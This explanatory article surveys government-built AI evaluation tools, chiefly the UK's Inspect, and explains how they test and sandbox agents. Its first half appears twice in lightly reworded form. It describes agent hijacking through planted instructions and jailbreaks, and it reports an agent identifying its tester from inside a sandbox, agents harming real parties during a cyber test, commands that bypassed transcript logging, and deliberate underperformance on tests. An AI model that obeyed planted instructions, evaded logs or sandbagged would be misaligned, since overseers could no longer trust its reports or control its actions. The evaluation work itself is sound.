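# Government agencies as builders and publishers of AI safety tools

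## What AI safety tools do governments publish, and why do they build them?

Government AI safety tools are programs, test sets and filters that public agencies write to check how AI systems behave or to screen their inputs and outputs. Agencies in the United Kingdom, Singapore and the United States publish the best-known ones, and much of the code is free to use.

On 10 May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, released Inspect, a software library for testing AI models. Inspect is free and available without registration under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, alter and sell the code provided they keep the copyright notice. The press release, UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), lists start-ups, academics, AI developers and foreign governments as intended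 users.

### Terms

An evaluation is a repeatable test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, with a rule for scoring the result. For example, a tester might ask a model two hundred chemistry questions and count the correct answers. Chatting informally with the model doesn't count as an evaluation, because nobody else can repeat or score the conversation. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of questions, so that different models answer the same questions and are scored by the same rule.

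An evaluation framework is software that feeds test items to a model, records what happens and computes scores. Inspect is a framework, so its users still have to choose or write a test before they can assess a model's safety.

Many recent tests concern agents, which are AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. GovTech, the Singaporean agency that builds software for other public bodies, describes the usual design in *What is Responsible AI?* (2025): a large language model (the kind behind chatbots) for reasoning, a memory, tools and a goal.

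An AI agent that summarises a user's inbox might read an email containing an instruction to send all the user's files to a stranger. Security researchers call this agent hijacking. An evaluation would run the agent through many such inboxes and count how often it follows the planted instruction. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses, so a red team would keep rewriting the email until one version worked. A guardrail is a filter that screens what goes into or comes out of an AI system while it is in use, so it might catch the malicious email on the way in or the stolen files on the way out. Evaluations and red teaming produce information about a system, and only the guardrail directly changes what happens to a user.

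Software is open source when its licence lets anyone read, use, change and redistribute the code. Inspect meets that definition, and so does Dioptra, a testing platform from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Dioptra uses a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which is more familiar from photographs and articles than from software. According to Dioptra's documentation, this is because US law gives no domestic copyright in the work of federal employees, so NIST can license only the parts that contractors wrote and whatever rights it holds abroad.

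### What else a state can do, and how much it can publish

A government can do four things about AI safety: make rules, use its purchasing power, fund other people's work, or hire engineers to write software. Writing software is the least common. The European Union made rules with its AI Act. In the United States, NIST says its AI centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when federal bodies buy AI. As for funding, the British government was putting £1.5 billion into computing capacity for government and academia in 2024, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

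These overlap in practice, since an agency that builds a test can later write it into a contract or a rule. But of the four, only building leaves the agency with a product whose users report bugs and expect the next version.

Agencies also differ in how much they release. Inspect is open source. GovTech offers Litmus and Sentinel as a service to public agencies. Litmus tests an application before launch, Sentinel supplies guardrails once it is live, and both run on a GovTech platform called AI Guardian. Other publications are written guidance. GovTech has a Responsible AI Playbook for public officers, and in November 2026 NIST released a draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much more a person can do with an AI system's help.

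Anyone can check Inspect's code for mistakes because it is public, whereas users of a closed service see only its results. But when test items are also public, developers may train their models on them, on purpose or by accident. A NIST programme called AITE is a compromise. Developers submit their models and NIST supplies common scoring methods and metrics, but the test data stay unavailable for training, according to CDO Magazine.

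### The main tools

The table lists the tools in order of first release. "Latest dated state" gives the most recent date for which a version or official description shows the tool's condition.

| Tool | Publisher | Purpose | First release | Licence or access | Latest dated state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit AI Verify Foundation | Tests AI systems against governance principles | Pilot in 2022, open code in June 2023 | Apache 2.0 (open source) | GovTech described it as the testing toolkit for public and private sectors, November 2025 |
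| Dioptra | NIST, United States | Runs and tracks experiments on AI models, including attacks on them | Early version in 2022, version 1.0.0 in July 2024 | Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 | Version 1.0.0, with "on-going improvements" |
| Inspect | AISI, United Kingdom | Framework for evaluating language models and agents | 10 May 2024 | MIT (open source) | Version 0.3.271, 26 September 2026 |
| Project Moonshot | AI Verify Foundation, Singapore | Benchmarks and red teaming for language-model applications | May 2024 | Apache 2.0 (open source) | Open beta from May 2024 |
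| LionGuard | GovTech, Singapore | Guardrail for Singapore's languages | 2024 | Model open for download | LionGuard 2, November 2025 |
| AgentDojo-Inspect | US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST | Tests whether attackers can hijack an agent | February 2025 | NIST's own licence | Catalogue entry of March 2025 |
| Litmus | GovTech, Singapore | Safety tests before an application's launch | In service by November 2025 | Service for public agencies | GovTech recommended it to agencies, November 2025 |
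| Sentinel | GovTech, Singapore | Guardrails for live applications | In service by November 2025 | Service for public agencies | GovTech recommended it to agencies, November 2025 |

AISI can fairly claim that Inspect was an early framework for large language models, but broader claims that it came first don't hold up well. AISI announced it as the first AI safety testing platform that a state-backed body had released for wider use. *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024), published on Interoperable Europe, the European Commission's portal for public-sector software, describes it as the first open-source AI evaluation tool of any kind. But Singapore had opened AI Verify's code almost a year before Inspect appeared. A NIST spokesperson also told SC Media that open development of Dioptra began in 2022, though NIST regarded the code as a pre-release until 26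 July 2024 (*NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*).

Inspect also shows the clearest signs of continuous work. The September 2026 package, UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), is still labelled "beta" after more than two years, but its version number suggests frequent releases. AISI has also built other tools around Inspect. It developed Inspect Scout with an outside group, Meridian Labs, to search transcripts, which are logs of agents' messages and actions. NIST staff advised on its features. In October 2026, UK AISI released *Transect* (2026), an open-source package that turns a long transcript into an interactive report, so that a reviewer can see where an agent got stuck instead of relying on the final score.

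AgentDojo-Inspect came about differently, by combining work from a university and two governments. Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, wrote the original AgentDojo. The American institute copied it, repaired faulty tasks, removed some weak ones, added new attacks and connected it to the British framework, according to the catalogue entry for the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025).

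*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an open benchmark from China, is a borderline case of a government tool. It sorts AI risks into 94 kinds and reports tests of 22 models, and the benchmark is available on a public code site. The researchers work at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and related bodies. The academy is a state institution, but the paper presents the benchmark as the researchers' own proposal, so it is closer to academic work than to an agency's product.

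#### Changes of name

The British and American institutes have both changed their names, which makes the documents confusing to read. AISI became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and kept its initials. (Inspect's code sits in an online repository labelled with the initials of BEIS, a ministry that the government broke up in 2023.)

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which both NIST and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) use. The likely cause is an executive order of 29 September 2026, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), in which President Trump replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". US government documents since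 then tend to use "SI" for the same systems that everyone else calls "AI".

The American centre's output has also been uneven. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. But the centre published its draft on uplift sixteen days later.

The international network that links these bodies has also dropped "safety" from its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

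### Why agencies build

The economic argument is that a shared testing framework is a public good. One team can use it without leaving less for others, and once the code is open, nobody can exclude those who did not pay. A company that builds one for everyone pays the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. So one would expect companies to keep building private versions for their own needs and leave the common version unbuilt.

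Apollo Research, which evaluates advanced AI models, had written its own evaluation framework and run tens of thousands of test samples on it. After a three-month trial of Inspect, the British government's framework, Apollo decided to retire its own and build all new evaluations on Inspect. In *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024), it gave "avoiding duplication of effort" as a reason and complained that moving its tests into partners' frameworks had been painful. I trust this decision more than a general endorsement because Apollo gave up working software to make the change.

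## What AI safety tools do governments publish, and why do they build them?

Government AI safety tools are programs, test sets and filters that public agencies write to check how AI systems behave or to screen their inputs and outputs. Agencies in the United Kingdom, Singapore and the United States publish the best-known ones, and much of the code is free to use.

On 10 May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, released Inspect, a software library for testing AI models. AISI chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the code if they keep the copyright notice. Its press release, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), lists start-ups, academics, AI developers and foreign governments as intended users.

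### Terms

An evaluation is a repeatable test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, with a rule for scoring the result. For example, an evaluator might ask a model two hundred chemistry questions and count the correct answers. An informal conversation with the model doesn't qualify, because nobody else can repeat or score it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items given to different models under the same scoring rule.

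An evaluation framework is software that feeds test items to a model, records what happens and computes scores. Inspect is a framework, so downloading it does not show whether a given model is safe, and somebody still has to choose or write the test.

Many recent tests concern agents, which are AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. GovTech, Singapore's Government Technology Agency, builds software for other public bodies. Its *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) describes the usual agent as a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) that does the reasoning, plus a memory, tools and a goal.

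Suppose an AI agent is summarising a user's inbox, and one email contains an instruction to send all the user's files to a stranger. Security researchers call this agent hijacking. An evaluation would run the agent through many such inboxes and count how often it follows the planted instruction. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses, so a red team would keep rewriting the email until one version worked. A guardrail filters what goes into or comes out of an AI system while it is in use, so it might catch the malicious email on the way in or the stolen files on the way out. Evaluations and red teaming produce information about a system, while a guardrail directly changes what happens to its users.

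Software is open source when its licence lets anyone read, use, change and redistribute the code. Inspect meets that definition. So does Dioptra, a testing platform from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), although its licence, Creative Commons Attribution, is more commonly used for photographs and articles than for software. Dioptra's documentation explains that US law gives no domestic copyright in the work of federal employees, so NIST can license only the rights it holds from contractors and any rights it has abroad.

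### What else a state can do, and how much it can publish

Writing software is one of four things a government can do about AI safety. It can also make rules, as the European Union did with its AI Act. It can use its buying power. NIST says its AI centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when federal bodies buy AI. And it can fund other people's work. According to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the British government was putting £1.5 billion into computing capacity for government and academia.

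These overlap, since an agency that builds a test can later write it into a contract or a rule. But building a tool leaves the agency with a product whose users report bugs and expect new versions.

Agencies also differ in how much they release. Inspect is open source. GovTech offers Litmus and Sentinel, both part of its AI Guardian platform, as a service for public agencies. Litmus tests an application before launch, and Sentinel supplies guardrails once it is live. Other publications are written guidance, such as GovTech's Responsible AI Playbook for public officers. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST invites comment on a draft about measuring how much an AI system increases what a person can do.

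Because Inspect is open, anyone can read its code and find a mistake in it, whereas users of a closed service see only its results. But developers may train their models, on purpose or by accident, on test items that anyone can download. A NIST programme called AITE falls between full openness and a closed service. CDO Magazine reports that developers submit their models, NIST supplies common scoring methods and metrics, and the test data stay unavailable for training.

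### The main tools

The table runs in order of first release. "Latest dated state" gives a recent version or official description that fixes the tool's condition.

| Tool | Publisher | Purpose | First release | Licence or access | Latest dated state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit AI Verify Foundation | Tests AI systems against governance principles | Pilot in 2022, open code in June 2023 | Apache 2.0 (open source) | GovTech described it as a testing toolkit for public and private sectors, November 2025 |
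| Dioptra | NIST, United States | Runs and tracks experiments on AI models, including attacks on them | Early version in 2022, version 1.0.0 in July 2024 | Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 | Version 1.0.0, with "on-going improvements" |
| Inspect | AISI, United Kingdom | Framework for evaluating language models and agents | 10 May 2024 | MIT (open source) | Version 0.3.271, 26 September 2026 |
| Project Moonshot | AI Verify Foundation, Singapore | Benchmarks and red teaming for language-model applications | May 2024 | Apache 2.0 (open source) | Open beta from May 2024 |
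| LionGuard | GovTech, Singapore | Guardrail for Singapore's languages | 2024 | Model open for download | LionGuard 2, November 2025 |
| AgentDojo-Inspect | US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST | Tests whether attackers can hijack an agent | February 2025 | NIST's own licence | Catalogue entry of March 2025 |
| Litmus | GovTech, Singapore | Safety tests before an application's launch | In service by November 2025 | Service for public agencies | GovTech recommended it to agencies, November 2025 |
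| Sentinel | GovTech, Singapore | Guardrails for live applications | In service by November 2025 | Service for public agencies | GovTech recommended it to agencies, November 2025 |

AISI can fairly claim that Inspect was an early state-built framework for large language models, but two broader claims about it don't hold up well. AISI announced it as the first AI safety testing platform that a state-backed body had released for wider use. *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024), on the European Commission's Interoperable Europe portal for public-sector software, presents it as the first open-source AI evaluation tool of any kind. Singapore had opened AI Verify's code almost a year before Inspect appeared. A NIST spokesperson also told SC Media, for *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*, that open development of Dioptra began in 2022,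 though the code remained a pre-release until 26 July 2024.

Inspect's developers also continue to update it. The September 2026 package, UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), is still labelled "beta" after more than two years, but its version number suggests frequent releases. Other tools have been built around Inspect. AISI and an outside group, Meridian Labs, built Inspect Scout, which analyses transcripts, the logs of agents' messages and actions. NIST staff advised on its features. UK AISI's *Transect* (2026), an open-source package released in October 2026, turns a long transcript into an interactive report, so that a reviewer can see where an agent got stuck instead of relying on the final score.

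AgentDojo-Inspect builds on AgentDojo, which was written by researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. The U.S. AI Safety Institute copied the original, repaired faulty tasks, removed some weak ones, added new attacks and connected it to the British framework, according to the catalogue entry for *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025).

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an open benchmark from China, sorts AI risks into 94 kinds and tests 22 models. It is available on a public code site. Its authors work at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and related bodies. The benchmark is a borderline case of a government tool because the academy is a state institution, but the authors present it as their own proposal, which makes it closer to academic work than to an agency's product.

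### Changes of name

The British and American institutes have both changed their names, which makes the documents confusing to read. AISI became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and kept its initials. (Inspect's code sits in an online repository that still bears the initials of BEIS, a ministry that the government broke up in 2023.)

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The likely cause is an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST accordingly uses "SI" instead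 of "AI" in its newer documents.

The American centre's output has also been uneven. On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026), but the centre released its draft on uplift sixteen days later.

The international network that links these bodies has also dropped "safety" from its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

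### Why agencies build

The economic argument is that a shared testing framework is a public good. One team's use of it does not limit another's, and once the code is open, nobody can exclude those who did not pay. A company that builds a framework for everyone bears the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. One would therefore expect companies to repeatedly build private versions for their own needs instead of a shared one.

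Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, had written its own testing framework and run tens of thousands of test samples on it. After a three-month trial of Inspect, the British framework, it decided to retire its own and build all new evaluations on Inspect. Its announcement, *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024), gives "avoiding duplication of effort" as a reason and adds that moving tests into partners' frameworks had been painful. Apollo's decision counts for more than a general endorsement would, because it gave up working software to switch.

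It is still one organisation, and its experience doesn't show that only a state could have supplied the common version. ETH Zurich released AgentDojo without a government agency as publisher. Government staff may contribute most by maintaining existing tools. In CAISI's *Technical Blog* on agent hijacking, the centre's engineers describe spending several days on AgentDojo, fixing bugs and adding tests for risks it had left out, and most of the bug fixes went back into the Zurich original. Repairing somebody else's test earns little in sales or academic credit, so this work is plausibly undersupplied, though that is an inference from incentives and nobody has measured it here.

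A second argument for building these tools is that a government that cannot test a model has to take the developer's word for what it does. When Ian Hogarth, AISI's first chair, arrived in June 2023, the responsible department employed one AI researcher; within a year AISI had more than thirty technical staff. NIST gave a similar reason for Dioptra. ADMIN Magazine's *NIST Releases Open Source Tool for Assessing Risk of AI Models* quotes NIST's hope that government agencies and smaller businesses would use the platform "to assess AI developers' claims about their systems' performance".

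There is decent evidence that testing gives governments information of their own. In April 2024 AISI tested publicly available models and found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, could defeat the built-in safeguards. But having testing software does not give a government access to companies' models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. The American centre also works through voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

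Another limit of the argument from state capacity is that it justifies building a testing tool but not publishing it, since an agency could keep the tool secret. In *Case Study* (2024), J.J. Allaire, who leads Inspect's development, argues that publishing lets outsiders examine the methods and lets contributors from other organisations improve them.

Hogarth also held that officials learn by making things. He wrote in the progress report that government "can only keep pace if it can ship fast and iterate". The evidence for this is harder to interpret. AISI's experimental agents ranked in the top three on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants, in May 2024, so the institute plainly had people who could build. But it had recruited many of them for that ability, and the ranking could reflect either officials learning by building or the government hiring well. The difference may not matter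 much to a ministry at first, but it matters when the original hires leave, because the work then depends on whether anyone else has learned the skill.

The argument from language is the most specific to one country. LionGuard 2 covers English, Singlish (Singapore's variety of English, which mixes in words from Malay and Chinese languages), Chinese and Malay, but it only partly covers Tamil, which is also one of Singapore's four official languages. A company with customers worldwide has little commercial reason to learn what counts as a slur in Singlish, and a filter trained mostly on American text may miss one. Running commercial filters and LionGuard 2 on the same local text would show whether the commercial ones actually do worse.

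Publishers also want influence, and they say so openly. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary at the time, said that releasing Inspect "cements our position as the world leader in this space". Allaire writes of influencing the standards that others in the market follow. CAISI's remit includes working with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". This motive doesn't make the tools worse, but it does mean that a government might keep publishing software after the public-good argument for it had weakened, or stop when publishing no longer brought prestige.

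### Could free state tools crowd out private testers?

A firm that sells evaluation software has to pay its engineers from its sales. A government can give away a comparable product because taxpayers have already covered the cost. Customers may then leave the private product even if it is somewhat better, investors may lose interest in the field, and the state may become the main supplier in a market it only meant to support.

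The reply is that new testing firms can also build on a free framework. A firm that starts from Inspect can skip the work of connecting to models, logging results and isolating agents from real systems, and spend its money on designing good tests and interpreting the results. The MIT licence also allows it to sell a modified version. Allaire claims that the open-source approach "has significantly lowered the barriers to entry", but he gives no figures and, as Inspect's lead developer, is not a neutral source.

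Both effects can be real at once because they affect different businesses. Inspect competes with anyone who sells a general-purpose framework and helps anyone who sells testing as a service. Apollo's switch is evidence for the second effect, since Apollo is an evaluator that no longer has to maintain its own framework and has continued evaluating. The switch is little evidence about the first effect because Apollo had built that framework for its own use.

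The objection seems stronger against Litmus and Sentinel. When GovTech supplies tests and guardrails directly to agencies, a private vendor may lose the Singaporean government as a customer and get no open code to build on. The objection seems weaker against LionGuard, at least if the argument from language is right, because few private vendors would be selling Singlish filters.

To show whether government tools crowd out private ones, researchers would need data from firms on how many sold evaluation frameworks before May 2024, how many of those still do, and how many newer testing firms run their work on Inspect. A fall in the number of framework sellers would not prove that the government caused it, since these sellers also compete with free software from universities and other companies.

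## How does the UK's Inspect test an AI model?

An Inspect test is a short Python program that combines three parts. A dataset holds the test items, a solver defines how the model attempts each item, and a scorer grades the result. The documentation for UK AISI's *Inspect* calls this combination a task.

### One test from start to finish

One of the examples in the documentation tests how well a model gives advice on computer security. Its dataset is a table with two columns. The "input" column contains questions, such as how to store passwords for a login system. The "target" column contains what a good answer should include, which for that question is a strong hashing algorithm with a salt. (Hashing scrambles a password irreversibly, and a salt is random text that makes two identical passwords scramble differently.)

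The solver in this example has two steps. It gives the model a standing instruction to answer as a security expert in a few words, then sends the question and collects the reply. An older home page for UK AISI's *Inspect* describes a more elaborate solver, used to test whether a model can keep track of who knows what in a short story. It tells the model to reason step by step, collects an answer and then has the model criticise its own work. The same model may score differently on the same questions when the solver changes, so a score always reflects both the model and the solver.

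The scorer must recognize a correct answer however it is worded. In the security example, a language model judges whether the reply matches the target. By default, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user names a different grader. The documentation's example has a Google model grade an OpenAI one. Anyone reading a published Inspect score should check which model graded the answers.

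The scorer for a multiple-choice test simply compares the model's chosen letter with the correct one. On a mathematics test, comparing text would mark "3+2x" wrong when the target is "2x+3", so the documentation shows how to write a custom scorer that asks a model whether the two expressions are equivalent.

The user runs the test by typing one command with the names of the test and the model. Inspect works through the items, computes the overall score and writes a log to a folder on the user's computer. A viewer in the web browser shows the overall score and each item separately. A sceptical colleague can open the items that the model failed and check whether the model or the grader was wrong.

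### One test, many models

The user can name the model in the command instead of in the program that defines the task. Changing "openai/gpt-6-luna" to "anthropic/claude-sonnet-4-6" in the command then runs the same questions, solver and scorer on another company's model. Inspect has built-in connections to more than 20 providers and can also run models on the user's own hardware. Without this common interface, a tester comparing five companies' models might have to write five connections, and differences between those connections could affect the scores.

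Even with a common interface, a comparison may be unfair because the same wording may suit one model better than another. A tester could tune the prompt for each model, but there are far too many possible prompts to try them all, and the model that got the most attention would have an advantage. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) report that they chose to leave prompts untuned in the collection they maintain. They acknowledge that this makes testing more consistent but can hide what a model is capable of.

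### What an agent test adds

A question-and-answer test can end when the model replies, but an agent test has to let the model act, so it needs tools, limits and a safe place to run. The documentation's example is a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard form of hacking practice in which the player searches a computer for a secret string of text called the flag.

The solver here is a loop in which the model reasons about what to do, requests a tool, reads the result and repeats until it submits an answer. It has one tool for running commands on a Linux machine and another for running Python code. A limit of 30 messages keeps a stuck agent from running indefinitely. Users can also cap time, cost or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The model may submit up to three answers, which the scorer checks for the flag. A pass therefore means the model found the flag within three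 attempts and 30 messages. The same model might do worse with one attempt, or better with 300 messages.

The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep its actions from reaching real systems. Inspect, the software that runs and scores the test, stays outside the sandbox, according to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. When the model requests a command, Inspect sends it into the sandbox, collects the output and returns it to the model. AISI acknowledges that a sandboxed agent might one day try to attack Inspect's code through this channel.

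The toolkit offers three kinds of sandbox. Docker containers are the easiest to start with. Kubernetes, a system for managing many containers, suits larger simulated environments. Proxmox runs full virtual machines, which isolate an agent more strongly, and AISI intends it for high-risk tests. Under an accompanying protocol, the tester decides separately which tools the agent may use, how well the sandbox must protect its host computer, and which networks the agent can reach. An agent that does research on the web, for example, needs a network connection but may not need to run code.

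A sandbox can contain an agent and still reveal information to it. In April 2026 AISI placed an agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. An agent that recognises its tester may behave differently, which could spoil a test even if nothing escapes. Containment is also a practical problem for AISI, which disclosed in August 2026 that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations.

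The log has weak points too. UK AISI's release notes from autumn 2026 list a fix that prevents an agent's commands from bypassing transcript recording. Before that fix, a reviewer could have read a whole transcript and missed something the agent did.

### Inspect Evals

AISI created Inspect Evals, a shared collection of ready-made tests, with Canada's Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* described "dozens" of evaluations at the launch in November 2024. The collection had more than 70 by mid-2025 and more than 200 by June 2026, when AISI published *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Most of the tests need half a gigabyte of free memory, but a few that use Docker need up to 32 gigabytes, according to the package page for AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0*.

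In 2025 the maintainers sorted the collection into nine categories: agents, assistants, coding, cybersecurity, knowledge, mathematics, multimodal tasks (those with images or sound as well as text), reasoning and safeguards. For example, GPQA tests scientific knowledge, Cybench tests hacking skill and AgentHarm tests how well a model's safeguards hold up. Most of these categories measure what a model can do, which is relevant to safety only when the ability itself is dangerous, so a high score in mathematics is no evidence that a model is safe or unsafe.

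The entry for UK AISI's *AgentDojo*, the agent-hijacking test that began in Zurich, lists five suites of tasks set in simulated workplaces, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. The basic workplace suite has 40 legitimate user tasks and 14 malicious tasks. For instance, a user might ask the agent who else is coming to a networking event, while the agent also encounters a planted instruction to delete a file from the user's cloud drive.

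AgentDojo produces three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it, and utility under attack is the share it completes when planted instructions are present. The attack success rate is how often the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The scorer checks the state of the simulated world afterwards, for example whether a file is still there. AgentDojo avoids using a language model as the grader because the planted instructions could fool the grader too.

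The entry also lists Inspect's results beside those from the original leaderboard. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the attack success rates are close, at 8.5% in Inspect and 7.3% in the original. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, they are 31.4% and 47.7%, a gap far larger than the reported margin of 1.5 points. The Inspect version uses one fixed version of every task and its own handling of tool calls, and either could have contributed to the gap. Until the cause is known, it is safer to compare Inspect scores with each other than with figures from other papers.

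A good AgentDojo score also calls for caution because the public version includes only one attack, a message that claims to override the agent's earlier instructions. British and American government staff have developed better attacks but haven't published them, so an agent that resists the public attack may still be vulnerable to theirs.

### Reading what the agent did

UK AISI usually reports an agent's results as an average pass rate. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* points out that this average can hide important differences when used alone. An agent may fail because it can't do the task, it refuses, or the test is faulty.

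Suppose an agent is given 100 tasks, passes 40 and refuses 30. Its pass rate is 40% overall, but 57% on the 70 tasks it attempted. The 40% figure is a better guide to what an ordinary user would get. The 57% figure is closer to what the agent could do for someone who had found a way around its refusals, though the refused tasks might have been harder than the rest.

Inspect Scout helps testers make such distinctions across thousands of transcripts. It runs scanners, functions that take part of a transcript and return a readable result, such as whether the agent refused. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes ready-made scanners for refusals, attempts to call unavailable tools, and signs that the model knows it is being tested. A model that knows this might underperform on purpose. Scout can also read transcripts from outside Inspect, including those of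 Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*.

Some scanners search for fixed patterns and others use a language model, and both kinds can be wrong. In AISI's seven-step procedure, the tester therefore reads some transcripts manually before designing a scanner, then checks a sample of the scanner's results against human judgement. For subjective questions, such as whether an output was harmful, AISI suggests having several people label the sample.

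Transect builds on Scout for runs that are too long to read in full. It numbers each of the agent's outputs as a turn and places everything else on that timeline, including token use, messages from the human operator and the work of sub-agents (helpers to which the main agent delegates). Language models then divide the run into phases and label them using categories the tester defined beforehand. Each label links back to the turns it describes so that a reviewer can check it.

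UK AISI demonstrated Transect on an agent that had to invent a machine-learning method and write a research paper about it. The run produced about 13 million tokens, 89% of them in delegated work, and the main agent deployed sub-agents 79 times. The report showed a lot of operational work and manuscript writing but little sign of a sustained stage in which the agent generated hypotheses. Someone grading only the finished paper could easily have missed that. With only one run of one agent, we can't conclude that such agents generally skip this stage.

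The phase labels are also a model's judgement. Transect can run the same model several times or use several models, and it reports how well the labels agree. But models can agree on a wrong label, and the Transect paper acknowledges that showing the labels are correct would require comparing them with something like an expert's validated judgement. The built-in scanner for sub-agents has a narrower problem because it classifies them by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did.

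### The Engineering Playbook

AISI's Engineering Playbook, released on 18 June 2026, describes the infrastructure that surrounds a serious testing programme. It has five layers:

- Evaluate is the framework that runs and scores the tests.
- Isolate covers sandboxes, with containment matched to the risk of the work.
- Connect is a layer between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that an organisation can audit those calls and control their cost.
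- Run is the platform on which a researcher works, including the machine, the data and the computing power.
- Scale provides supercomputer-sized capacity for hosting the largest open-weight models, those whose trained parameters anyone can download.

Inspect supplies the Evaluate layer, and the sandboxing toolkit supplies code for the Isolate layer. A researcher with a laptop and an account at a model provider can run many question-and-answer tests with Inspect alone. An institute that wants to test dangerous abilities in many models also needs most of the other layers, and AISI says that every team attempting serious evaluation has tended to build them from scratch. Where no open-source code exists for a part, the Playbook only describes it, and newcomers have to build it themselves.

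### Is model A better than model B?

Suppose a tester runs two models on the same 200 questions. Model A gets 140 right and model B gets 128. These numbers are invented, but Abbas and colleagues describe this method for Inspect Evals.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 110 | 30 | 140 |
| A wrong | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.64, a difference of 0.06. The 200 questions are a sample of the similar questions the tester could have asked, and another 200 would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error (SE) measures the typical size of that variation.

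An unpaired analysis treats the two scores as if they came from unrelated tests. It computes a standard error for each model and combines them:

SE(A) = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.032

SE(B) = √(0.64 × 0.36 / 200) ≈ 0.034

SE(unpaired) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²) ≈ 0.047

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference:

0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.047, or about −0.03 to 0.15

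This throws away information, because both models answered the same questions. If their successes were unrelated, both would have been right on about 90 questions (0.70 × 0.64 × 200). In fact both were right on 110, because some questions are easy for both models and some are hard for both.

A paired analysis removes that shared difficulty by taking the difference between the models on each question. The difference is 1 when only A is right, −1 when only B is right, and 0 when they do equally well. The average difference is still 0.06. The standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the 200 differences spread around that average, gives the standard error:

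SD = √((30 + 18)/200 − 0.06²) ≈ 0.486

SE(paired) = SD / √200 ≈ 0.034

0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.034, or about −0.01 to 0.13

Neither analysis shows that A is better, because both intervals include zero. The 48 questions on which the models disagree don't show it either. A won 30 and B won 18, and 48 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about one time in nine. But the result doesn't show that the models are equal, since the paired interval is also compatible with A leading by 13 percentage points.

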